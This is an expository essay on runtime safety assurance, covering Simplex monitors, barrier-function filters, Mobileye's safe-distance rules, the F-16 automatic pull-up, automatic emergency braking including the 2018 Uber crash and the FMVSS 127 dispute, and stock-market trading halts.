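Engineers may be unable to prove that any backup controller for a group of fast aircraft works from every state. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids the need for such a proof by checking one specific plan at a time while the system runs.

The primary system proposes a command, and the backup builds a plan that begins with that command and ends in a state that stays safe indefinitely. The plan might end with a drone on a landing pad or an aircraft circling until a person intervenes. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If nothing goes wrong in the simulation, the vehicle carries out the first command and the monitor stores the rest of the plan. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the vehicle follows the plan stored earlier.

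The proof now uses induction over plans. The system starts with a safe stored plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, so the system always has one to follow. Both controllers can be wrong without endangering anyone, provided the simulation matches reality and the first plan is safe.

A monitor that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this theorem, but the aircraft would circle forever. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the primary system keeps control throughout if every command it proposes is recoverable and the backup and monitor always find and accept a safe plan when one exists.

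The researchers tested the design on simulated F-16 fighters that started evenly spaced around a circle and flew towards the opposite side, putting them on course to meet in the middle. The backup used neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system for drones, which engineers had analysed mostly with two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. With stored plans and a separation limit of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. The design also interfered less when there was no need. In a test with four aircraft, the networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while the stored plans let them fly straighter and pass at 1,600 feet.

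With fifteen aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet, half a foot above the limit. That margin is enough in a simulation because the monitor and the simulated aircraft use the same equations. A real aircraft whose position is uncertain by ten feet could break the limit while following an approved plan, so its designers would have to include that uncertainty in the calculation.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

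A Simplex switch leaves the primary system alone until the last moment and then overrules it completely. A *barrier-function filter* starts earlier and changes each command as little as possible. Its designers choose a function *h* of the machine's state that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy the barrier condition:

*dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0*

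Here *dh/dt* is the rate at which *h* changes, and *α* is a function that is zero when *h* is zero and grows as *h* grows. Far inside the safe set, *α(h)* is large, so *h* may fall quickly. Near the edge, *h* may fall only slowly. At the edge, *α(h)* is zero, so *h* may not fall at all and the machine cannot leave the safe set. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the primary system's command.

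Take a car that approaches a wall at speed *v*, at distance *d*, with brakes that can slow it at up to *a*. A suitable function is the distance left over after full braking:

*h = d − v² / 2a*

If *α(h)* is *k × h*, working out *dh/dt* turns the barrier condition into a limit on the car's acceleration *u*:

*u ≤ a × (k × h / v − 1)*

For a car at 10 metres per second, with *a* at 4 m/s² and *k* at 0.5 per second, the limit tightens as the wall gets nearer:

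| Distance to the wall | *h* | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 42.5 metres | 30 | Speeding up by at most 2 m/s² |
| 32.5 metres | 20 | Holding the same speed |
| 22.5 metres | 10 | Braking at 2 m/s² or more |
| 12.5 metres | 0 | Braking at the full 4 m/s² |

At the same speed, a Simplex switch would do nothing until the car was about 12.5 metres from the wall, and then brake fully. Designers can make the filter behave more like the switch by choosing a larger *k*. With *k* at 2, the car could still accelerate when it was 22.5 metres from the wall.

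Finding *h* is the hard part. Distance alone does not work in this example. The brakes change the car's speed at once but its distance only later, so the condition puts no limit on the braking command. Mehmood and colleagues raise the related objection that a filter may reach a state where no command satisfies its condition, and then it has nothing to send. Hobbs and colleagues address this by choosing *h* so that some available command always satisfies the condition. Full braking always meets it for the car and the wall, but they call finding a large safe set of this kind the method's main challenge.

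Researchers have applied these filters to aircraft. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applies one to an ordinary flight controller to keep aircraft apart and inside an airspace boundary. *SAFE-TAXI* (2025) combines a barrier function with a controller that plans a short way ahead, so that taxiing aircraft avoid unexpected obstacles, and tests the combination in simulation and on a small fixed-wing aircraft.

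### A safe distance from the car in front

On a road, the obstacle is usually another car, so whether a distance is safe depends on what that car's driver does next. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye, is therefore based on fixed assumptions about how other road users behave. It is the best-known attempt at the provable envelope that Manheim describes.

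Suppose the car ahead brakes suddenly, at no more than *b*ₘₐₓ. The car behind needs a response time *ρ* before it brakes, and in the worst case it accelerates at *a* during that time. It then brakes at no less than *b*ₘᵢₙ. If the cars start at speeds *vᵣ* (rear) and *v_f* (front), the rear car covers this distance before it begins to brake:

*vᵣρ + ½aρ²*

By then its speed is *vᵣ + aρ*, so braking to a stop takes a further:

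*(vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b*ₘᵢₙ

The car ahead meanwhile travels *v_f² / 2b*ₘₐₓ before it stops. The safe distance is what the rear car covers minus what the front car covers, or zero if that is negative:

*d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b*ₘᵢₙ* − v_f² / 2b*ₘₐₓ

Comparing the stopping points is enough because the formula assumes that the front car brakes harder. Once the two cars have the same speed, the gap can only shrink until both have stopped, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end.

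Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) when the car ahead brakes at its maximum of 8 m/s². The rear car takes one second to respond and accelerates at 2 m/s² during that second, so it covers 31 metres and reaches 32 metres per second before it brakes. The front car needs 56.25 metres to stop. If the rear car can reliably brake at 4 m/s², it needs another 128 metres to stop, and the safe distance is about 103 metres. At 6 m/s², it needs about 85 metres, and the safe distance falls to about 60 metres.

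A car that keeps this distance, and brakes as the rules require whenever the gap becomes too short, will not hit the car ahead. The proof is again by induction from one safe moment to the next. But if the designers assumed braking of 6 m/s² and a wet road allows only 4, a car following at 60 metres hits the stopped car ahead at about 18 metres per second, or 67 kilometres per hour. The software has followed every rule and the proof contains no mistake, but the proof does not apply when the car can brake at only 4 m/s².

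The assumption about how hard the car ahead can brake matters too. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops 11 metres sooner, which is enough to cause a collision at the 60-metre distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car cannot know the front car's braking limit. If designers assume unlimited braking, they must treat every car ahead as stationary, and the safe distance at 6 m/s² rises to 116 metres, which is too long for normal traffic flow. The researchers want regulators to set reasonable values, but making those values public would not guarantee that they hold on every road.

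The rules are also meant only to ensure that an automated car never *causes* a crash, according to definitions that formalise the legal duty of care. They can't rule out every crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from driving into it. If every road user kept to the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no crashes. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the method's contribution as breaking safety down into concrete conditions that a program can check. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) works through separate formal proofs for cars that travel in the same direction and for cars that approach each other, where both have to brake. It assumes that a car stops completely before changing between forward and reverse.

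### The fighter aircraft that pulls itself up

In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the unverified primary system is a human pilot. Pilots of fast jets can black out in tight turns, lose their sense of direction, or concentrate so hard on a target that they fly into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in 2014.

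The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started to recover now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. The recovery is always a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. When the predicted path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the software carries out the manoeuvre. Because the manoeuvre is fixed, engineers can test it thoroughly in advance, and pilots recognise it from their training.

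In a 1995 study that helped set the system's timing, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, engineers chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still avoid the ground. If the system activates later than that, the activation does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

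In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed an order to recover three times. At the third call the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, and the jet levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had noticed the danger and knew the right response, but had no way to act except through the unconscious student.

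The system ends its manoeuvre as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain, and the pilot can interrupt it or switch the system off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" last. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order proved critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off. The designers therefore accept some missed activations. The system does not act during landing or refuelling, at very low speed, or when it detects a failure in equipment it depends on, a check that MCAS lacked for its one faulty sensor.

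Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and says the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths of this kind. Neither count is dated, and the Air Force was still using the system in March 2026, so the true number may be higher. Both counts include only successes, so calculating how reliable the system has been in service would also require counting the crashes it failed to prevent and the times it pulled up for no reason. Still, it is hard to see what else would have saved the pilot, at least in the 2016 case.

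### The taxiing aircraft and its monitors

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a similar safeguard around a neural network for an aircraft on the ground. The network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line of a runway or taxiway, and a steering controller uses the estimate. Aviation software standards expect software behaviour to be traceable to written requirements. Engineers at the aerospace company Collins could not do this for the network, so they tried to limit its effects instead.

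Three monitors estimate the same distance by other means. One uses satellite positioning, another finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third adds up measurements of acceleration. The system normally uses the satellite estimate, switches to the image-based one if that has the smaller error, and uses the acceleration-based one when it has neither. A contingency manager uses the chosen estimate to predict where the aircraft is heading and issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt.

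Slowing down is a useful alternative to stopping because an aircraft stopped on a runway can be in the way of others. It also shortens the distance the aircraft needs to stop and gives the network and the monitors more time to improve their estimates. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data. If they do, the aircraft can return to normal speed after a temporary intervention.

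To produce bad steering, the engineers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Both times, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report the number of runs or the size of the errors, so the demonstrations show that the monitors can catch a badly trained network, but not how often they would miss one.

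*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) pairs a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, with a conventional controller that follows the same path less well but more predictably. A monitor checks both the machine's state and the learned controller's proposed action. The paper also gives design conditions for stability, which the machine needs in addition to staying out of forbidden states.

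Path following suits Simplex because engineers already have conventional controllers that do it. Cofer asks whether designers can always find monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network they guard. On a runway they can, since satellite positioning and a map show where the centre line is without machine learning. A monitor for a car's emergency brakes has to detect a pedestrian about to step into the road, which a map can't show. It has to use cameras and radar, and may need a learned system of its own to interpret them.

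## Deciding when to stop: emergency braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has braked too lightly or not at all. It relies on imperfect sensor readings and uncertain predictions of what other people will do next, so designers have to choose how late it may act and how likely a crash must appear before it does.

### From sensor to brake

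Most systems use a radar, a camera or both. The radar measures an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return, and the camera helps to identify the object. Software then *tracks* the object, which means matching each new detection to earlier ones in order to estimate speed and direction. From these it predicts whether the object will be in the car's path. If so, it calculates the *time to collision*:

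*time to collision = gap / closing speed*

A car travelling at a constant 100 kilometres per hour, 70 metres behind a stopped car, will hit it in 2.5 seconds. If the car ahead is moving at a constant 80 kilometres per hour instead, the time to collision is 12.6 seconds.

The formula assumes that both cars hold their speed. If two cars are 12 metres apart and both travelling at 50 mph, the time to collision is undefined because the gap is not closing. If the one in front then brakes at 5 m/s², the time to collision drops below two seconds within a second. The safe-distance rules that Mobileye proposed would forbid such a short gap, but an emergency braking system has to handle it because some drivers follow that closely.

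In May 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a rule that divides the response into three functions. A forward collision warning alerts the driver with a sound and a symbol. If the driver does nothing, crash imminent braking applies the brakes. If the driver brakes too gently, dynamic brake support adds the missing force. Many systems also brake partially before they brake fully.

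### The last moment to brake

Suppose a car is closing on a stopped car at 62 mph, or about 27.8 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it at 9 m/s². It needs *v² / 2a*, or about 43 metres, to stop. At its current speed it would cover that distance in about 1.5 seconds, so the system must brake before the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds. For any speed, dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives:

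*last moment to brake = v / 2a*

At 25 mph the answer is only 0.6 seconds. The faster the car, the further ahead the system has to predict.

In practice it must decide earlier still, because brakes take time to build up pressure. If that costs 0.3 seconds, the system in the 62 mph example must decide 51 metres away, with 1.8 seconds left. Being slightly late is surprisingly expensive:

| Full braking starts | Speed at impact |
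|---|---|
| At the last moment | No impact |
| 0.1 seconds later | 25 km/h |
| 0.2 seconds later | 36 km/h |
| 0.5 seconds later | 57 km/h |

The first tenth of a second of delay matters most because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. Braking late is still far better than not braking. A car that starts braking half a second late hits at 57 km/h, with about a third of the energy it would have at 100 km/h without braking.

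At high speed, a driver can often steer around an obstacle after it is too late to brake. If the car must move two metres sideways to clear the obstacle and can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², the move takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed. At 62 mph, a driver with an empty lane alongside can therefore start steering up to roughly 0.6 seconds after the last moment to brake and still avoid the crash. Below about 36 mph, the driver can still brake in time after it is too late to steer.

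An earlier trigger causes more false activations even if the sensors make no mistakes, because more of the drivers it interrupts would have avoided the crash themselves. In an invented example, 1,000 drivers approach a stopped car at 62 mph, and five of them have not noticed it and will hit it. At 2.5 seconds before impact, all 1,000 are still heading for the car, so a system that braked then would interrupt 995 drivers who were about to brake or change lanes. At 1.5 seconds, perhaps 50 are still heading for it, and 45 of them are about to swerve. At 0.9 seconds, only six are still heading for it and five of them need the system to brake, but braking can no longer prevent the crashes.

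Partial braking gives the system more time to decide whether to brake fully. If the car in the example starts to slow at 4 m/s² with two seconds left, the system can delay full braking for almost 0.9 seconds and still prevent the crash. Without partial braking, it could delay for less than half a second. If the alarm turns out to be false, the car has lost some speed and the driver may be annoyed.

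### How sure the system should be

Let *p* be the probability that the car will crash unless the system brakes. This takes account of the chance that the sensors are wrong and the chance that the driver will steer clear. Let *C* be the cost of braking when there was no need, and *H* the harm that braking avoids when there was. As with a ship's gun that has received no permission to fire, the system should act when acting does less harm on average:

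*p × H > (1 − p) × C*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives the threshold:

*p > C / (C + H)*

If braking avoids 99 times as much harm as a false stop causes, the system should brake whenever the probability of a crash exceeds 1 per cent.

The threshold should change with the circumstances. A lorry close behind makes a needless stop more dangerous, and if it makes *C* five times larger, the threshold rises to almost 5 per cent. A needless stop can also leave a car standing in traffic, which has been a problem for robotaxis. Partial braking has a lower threshold because it does little harm when it is needless. If that harm is a tenth of what a needless full stop would cause, and partial braking prevents a third of the harm from a collision, the system should start it at a probability of about 0.3 per cent.

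The formula compares braking now with never braking, but a system that still has time can also wait, which usually brings better evidence. Waiting does no harm until the last moment when braking can still prevent a collision, so a designer would ideally apply the full-braking threshold just before then. After that, waiting for each extra reading makes the speed at impact much higher, as the table shows.

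### Why most alarms can be false

Real emergencies are rare, and this limits how often even an accurate detector can be right. Suppose a system assesses a million situations in which something ahead might be in the way, and ten of them would end in a crash. The detector recognises 99 per cent of real dangers and wrongly reacts to one harmless situation in a thousand. It catches about ten real dangers and raises about 1,000 false alarms:

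*share of alarms that are real = 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%*

A detector that correctly ignores 99.9 per cent of harmless situations is therefore wrong 99 per cent of the time when it raises the alarm. To make half its alarms real, its designers would have to cut false alarms to one in every 100,000 harmless situations.

If a crash does 99 times as much harm as a false stop, the break-even point for braking is almost exactly a 1 per cent chance of a crash. A regulator who counted only deaths, injuries and damage might accept a hundred needless stops for each crash prevented, but few drivers would.

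Requiring two sensors to agree helps a great deal if their mistakes are independent, but they rarely are. If they were, a radar and a camera that each react to one harmless situation in a thousand would both react to only one in a million, and together they would still recognise 98 per cent of real dangers. In practice, both sensors may correctly detect a parked car while the software is wrong about whether the road bends before it.

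### What the crash records show

PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, measured the effect on real roads in *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025). Nine manufacturers supplied equipment records for about 98 million vehicles, and MITRE, a non-profit research company, matched them with police reports of crashes in 16 states from 2016 to 2023. The matching identified 7.7 million vehicles that had been in a crash, 2.1 million of them in crashes relevant to the systems studied.

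Crash records do not show how far each car was driven, so a simple count of crashes would mostly reflect how common each car was. So the analysts compared crashes that a system might prevent with *control crashes*, which it should not affect. They also adjusted for differences among drivers, vehicles and conditions.

Cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) had 49 per cent fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle ahead than cars without it. The reduction was 46 per cent for models from 2015 to 2017 and 52 per cent for models from 2021 to 2023. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, had earlier estimated a 50 per cent reduction, so the main result looks reliable.

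The records do not show whether the system was switched on, so the 49 per cent is the effect of having it fitted. It is also the combined effect of warning and braking, since every car in the study with AEB also had a collision warning. The study measured only whether crashes happened, so a crash that braking made less severe still counted as a crash. The figure covers only the striking car, so it leaves out crashes in which a car with AEB brakes unnecessarily and is hit from behind.

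PARTS found that automatic emergency braking reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9 per cent. The IIHS had estimated a reduction of 25 to 27 per cent for pedestrians alone. Darkness may explain part of the weak result, since NHTSA reports that 77 per cent of pedestrian deaths and about half of pedestrian injuries happen in the dark. People can also change direction within a step, which makes it harder to predict whether they will be in the car's path two seconds later.

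### Phantom braking

Drivers call it *phantom braking* when a car brakes for something that is not there or not in the way. Honda described a typical case to regulators. The road curves left and a car is parked on the right-hand side, so the parked car is briefly straight ahead of the approaching one. NHTSA replied that a system with good enough technology would detect the curve and receive more data as it got closer.

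Some mistakes have had simpler causes. In 2021 Tesla recalled almost 12,000 cars after a software update disrupted communication between two computer chips. The fault could produce wrong estimates of other vehicles' speeds, and therefore of the time to collision, which could make the cars brake unexpectedly. In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints about braking with no obstacle ahead, and in 2024 it expanded the investigation to about three million.

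These cases show that phantom braking happens, but not how often. Most drivers who experience it probably never complain, and some who do may have failed to notice a real hazard. In its reply to carmakers' objections, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which has the same title as the May rule, NHTSA acknowledged that it lacked the data to estimate how often false braking occurs. It noted that manufacturers had recalled cars because unexpected braking could lead to a rear-end crash.

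### The crash in Tempe

Uber's attempt to avoid phantom braking contributed to the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An operator was in the driver's seat to supervise.

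NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

| Time before impact | How the software classified her | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds | By turns an unknown object and a vehicle | Continued |
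| 2.6 seconds | A bicycle, first standing still, then travelling along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 seconds | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 seconds | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Suppressed emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The sensors had detected her in plenty of time. At 44 mph, with brakes that can manage 9 m/s², the last moment to brake is about 1.1 seconds before impact. The failure was in the tracking. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her steady movement across the road. It then predicted her path from the new classification, assuming that a vehicle or a bicycle would travel along its lane and an unknown object would stay where it was.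 The software could recognise pedestrians, but its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

When the software finally recognised an emergency, it waited one second before acting. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the operator was supposed to take over. But the software did not alert her when the delay began. Its only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

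Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months. The board does not attribute those crashes to needless braking, but they make Uber's concern about it easier to understand. Under the threshold rule, a pause makes sense if the system can get better evidence while the car can still stop. Uber's pause began almost at the last moment to brake and used up nearly all the remaining time.

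After the pause, the software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but only if that would prevent the collision entirely. If it could not avoid a crash within its limits, it would sound the alert and slow the car gently. Uber had left it to the operator to decide whether to brake harder to reduce the force of the impact.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the pause alone would have changed little. Because another limit controlled how fast braking could build up, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Police calculated that the Volvo's brakes could slow it at about 9 m/s² on that road. With full braking that took 0.3 seconds to start, it would have hit her at about 19 mph.

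Volvo had already fitted the car with a collision warning and automatic braking system that could detect pedestrians and brake this hard, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to the two companies, the radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Engineers had removed an independent backup because they had not built a way to switch control to it.

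Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the simulations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse, but it would have had to be much worse to match what happened.

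The operator was the last safeguard, but she looked down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before impact. Test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for not planning for the well-known tendency of people to stop paying attention when they supervise automation that usually works.

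Uber changed all three parts of the design after the crash. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, and it braked as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not prevent a collision. Volvo's braking system stayed on.

### The American rule

In 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to require automatic braking, and the agency issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which covers nearly all new cars, vans and light trucks. The systems must operate between about 6 and 90 mph for vehicles ahead, and between about 6 and 45 mph for pedestrians. In track tests, the car must not touch the vehicle in front at speeds up to 62 mph. It must also avoid a pedestrian dummy in daylight and darkness.

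In two further tests for false activations, the car drives over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars, and must not brake hard in either case. These are sensible tests of known problems, but they can't establish an error rate, because a system that wrongly reacts to one harmless situation in a thousand would very probably pass both.

The rule also forbids a button whose only purpose is to turn AEB off. Carmakers wanted one, partly because of drivers' complaints. In a Consumer Reports survey cited by a dealers' association, only 59 per cent of respondents were satisfied with their systems. The corresponding United Nations regulation lets drivers switch the system off if this takes at least two deliberate actions and the system comes back on the next time the car starts. NHTSA decided that an off switch would reduce the safety benefits, but it lets manufacturers design the system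 to turn off automatically in some situations, for example when the driver selects a towing mode and hard braking could make a trailer swing round.

The designers of the F-16's automatic pull-up made the opposite choice. They let pilots turn it off and put avoiding nuisance ahead of preventing crashes. The difference is partly justified, because an F-16 pilot who disables the system mainly risks the pilot's own life, while a driver who disables AEB also endangers pedestrians. But a driver who cannot switch off a bad system has to drive with it until the manufacturer repairs it.

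### The dispute over false braking

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers, asked a federal appeals court in January 2025 to review the rule. Its president had said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the court put the case on hold in February while the new administration reconsidered the standard.

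The carmakers' main technical argument is that to avoid all contact at high speed, a car must brake earlier, when the evidence is weaker and the driver may still steer clear. Toyota pointed out that no system can determine what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen said the same of pedestrians, who may stop or turn back by themselves. In a simulation by the Alliance, a car had to respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid a pedestrian who appeared from behind an obstruction, which is faster than a human driver following close behind could react.

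NHTSA called these objections largely speculative because the companies had no data showing that false braking would increase. The agency had no data on this either, and its cost-benefit analysis assumed that cars built to the new standard would brake falsely as often as existing cars. That assumption is optimistic, because a system that triggers earlier with the same sensors and software will brake falsely more often. But better equipment can reduce both false braking and failures to brake, and the agency expected manufacturers to improve theirs.

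NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, with benefits 17 to 21 times the cost. Extra false braking would have to cause roughly $6 billion in harm a year to cancel out those benefits. That seems unlikely, but much less false braking could still make drivers dislike the system.

Toyota and Volkswagen proposed allowing contact at up to 10 km/h, which would have relaxed the timing very little. A car whose brakes slow it at 9 m/s² could start braking only 43 centimetres later, which at 50 mph is a fiftieth of a second. The moment of braking varied by much more than that, at least 0.15 seconds, when NHTSA tested three cars at lower speeds in research that the Alliance cited in its petition. A car that brakes 0.15 seconds late at 25 mph hits at about 20 km/h, twice the proposed limit.

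For pedestrians, the agency also had a direct reason to refuse. It calculated that the allowance would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 34 more serious ones and one more death each year. Even a pedestrian hit at less than 5 mph has a 75 per cent chance of a minor injury.

The Alliance also objected to using recalls to deal with false braking, arguing that it was unfair to punish manufacturers for a side effect of meeting the standard. NHTSA answered that the standard does not require any car to brake unnecessarily, and that investigators can look at individual cases that no fixed test would cover. Leaving those cases to investigators is reasonable, but a recall comes only after enough cars have braked unnecessarily on public roads.

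### The proposed delay

The standard is due to apply to most new vehicles from September 2029. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the date to September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The proposal is open for public comment, so the 2029 deadline still applies.

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* justifies the extension by citing preliminary tests in which 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected" and that the extra time would help make the systems reliable and trusted.

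Two years earlier the agency had been much more optimistic. It had found one 2023 model, cheaper than the average new car, that avoided contact in almost every test. It also cited IIHS tests in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 43 mph. The share of models that avoided it in every run had risen from 10 per cent for 2023 to 56 per cent for 2024. The new announcement gives no comparable figures, so it is hard to tell whether progress has stalled or the agency has become more cautious. Darkness and high speed were the hardest conditions in 2024 too.

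Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of safety groups and insurers, called the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It noted that the 2024 rule had given manufacturers more than five years to comply, and that 90 per cent of new cars have some form of AEB. It also found it odd for the government to delay the rule while speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

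A system can count as AEB and still fail the new tests, so the 90 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The claim that waiting would lead to more deaths is easier to defend. By the agency's estimate, two more years of new cars without the standard would mean about 700 deaths that the standard could have prevented. The true number would probably be lower, since some manufacturers will meet the standard early.

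The agency is also asking the public for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. In 2024 it told carmakers that it knew of no source for data on how much the rule would increase false braking.

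## Trading halts and kill switches in financial markets

Stock exchanges keep much better records of their forced stops than carmakers do, logging the time of every halt and the prices before and after it. The United States introduced trading halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Many people blamed that crash partly on *program trading*, in which computers buy or sell whole baskets of shares. Markets are the longest-running public test of forced halts on automated systems.

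Records rarely show whether a trading halt was a false activation. If an exchange stops trading while prices are falling, nobody can observe the price that shares would have reached without the halt. False activations are easier to identify in cars, because anyone can check that the road was empty when a car braked for a shadow.

### From one order to the whole market

The broker makes the first check on an order to buy or sell shares. In the United States, the market access rule, or Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed set limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates. They must also block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a total credit or capital limit. The European Union has applied similar rules since 2018 under MiFID II, its main law on securities trading. These rules require firms that trade by algorithm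 to cap the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send.

The exchange then applies its own limits. CME Group, which runs Chicago's futures exchanges, described its limits on the E-mini in *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At the time, CME rejected any single order for more than 2,000 contracts, worth about $109 million. It also rejected offers to buy at more than 12 index points above the last price or to sell at more than 12 points below it. These limits catch typing errors but do not cap a trader's total position.

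A *price band* limits how far a share's price can move in a short time. For most of the day, US exchanges prevent trades in a large company's shares at more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If a share has averaged $100, nobody can trade it below $95. If the lowest asking price falls to $95 and buyers don't buy all the shares offered at that price within 15 seconds, trading in that share stops on every US exchange for five minutes. The band for most smaller companies is 10 per cent.

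MiFID II requires European exchanges to be able to halt or restrict trading after a large price move, but each exchange chooses its own thresholds. An amendment that member states had to adopt by September 2025 requires exchanges to publish the principles they use to set those thresholds. The EU has no halt that covers all its markets at once.

Many countries do have a market-wide *circuit breaker*, a forced halt that fires when a share index falls by a set percentage. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* gives the American thresholds, which differ a good deal from those that China tried in 2016:

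| Market | First halt | Second halt | Closed for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7%, for 15 minutes | 13%, for 15 minutes | 20% |
| South Korea | 8%, for 20 minutes | 15%, for 20 minutes | 20% |
| China, January 2016 | 5%, for 15 minutes | None | 7% |

These thresholds are heuristic envelopes in Manheim's sense. The American breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

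The remaining safeguard is a kill switch, which cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. European rules require trading firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately on every exchange, and require exchanges to have a kill switch too. The American market access rule requires automatic limits but doesn't mention a kill switch. Many exchanges offer one anyway. A kill switch can't reverse completed trades, so a firm that uses it late still owns whatever it bought.

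### Five seconds in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, leaving the Dow Jones index about 9 per cent down for the day, and then recovered almost as fast. Gensler (2010), head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, summarised the official investigation that October in *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference*. He said traders were already nervous about European debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the volume of waiting orders to buy E-mini futures had shrunk to 45 per cent of its level earlier in the day. A large investor then began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth $4.1 billion, through an automated program.

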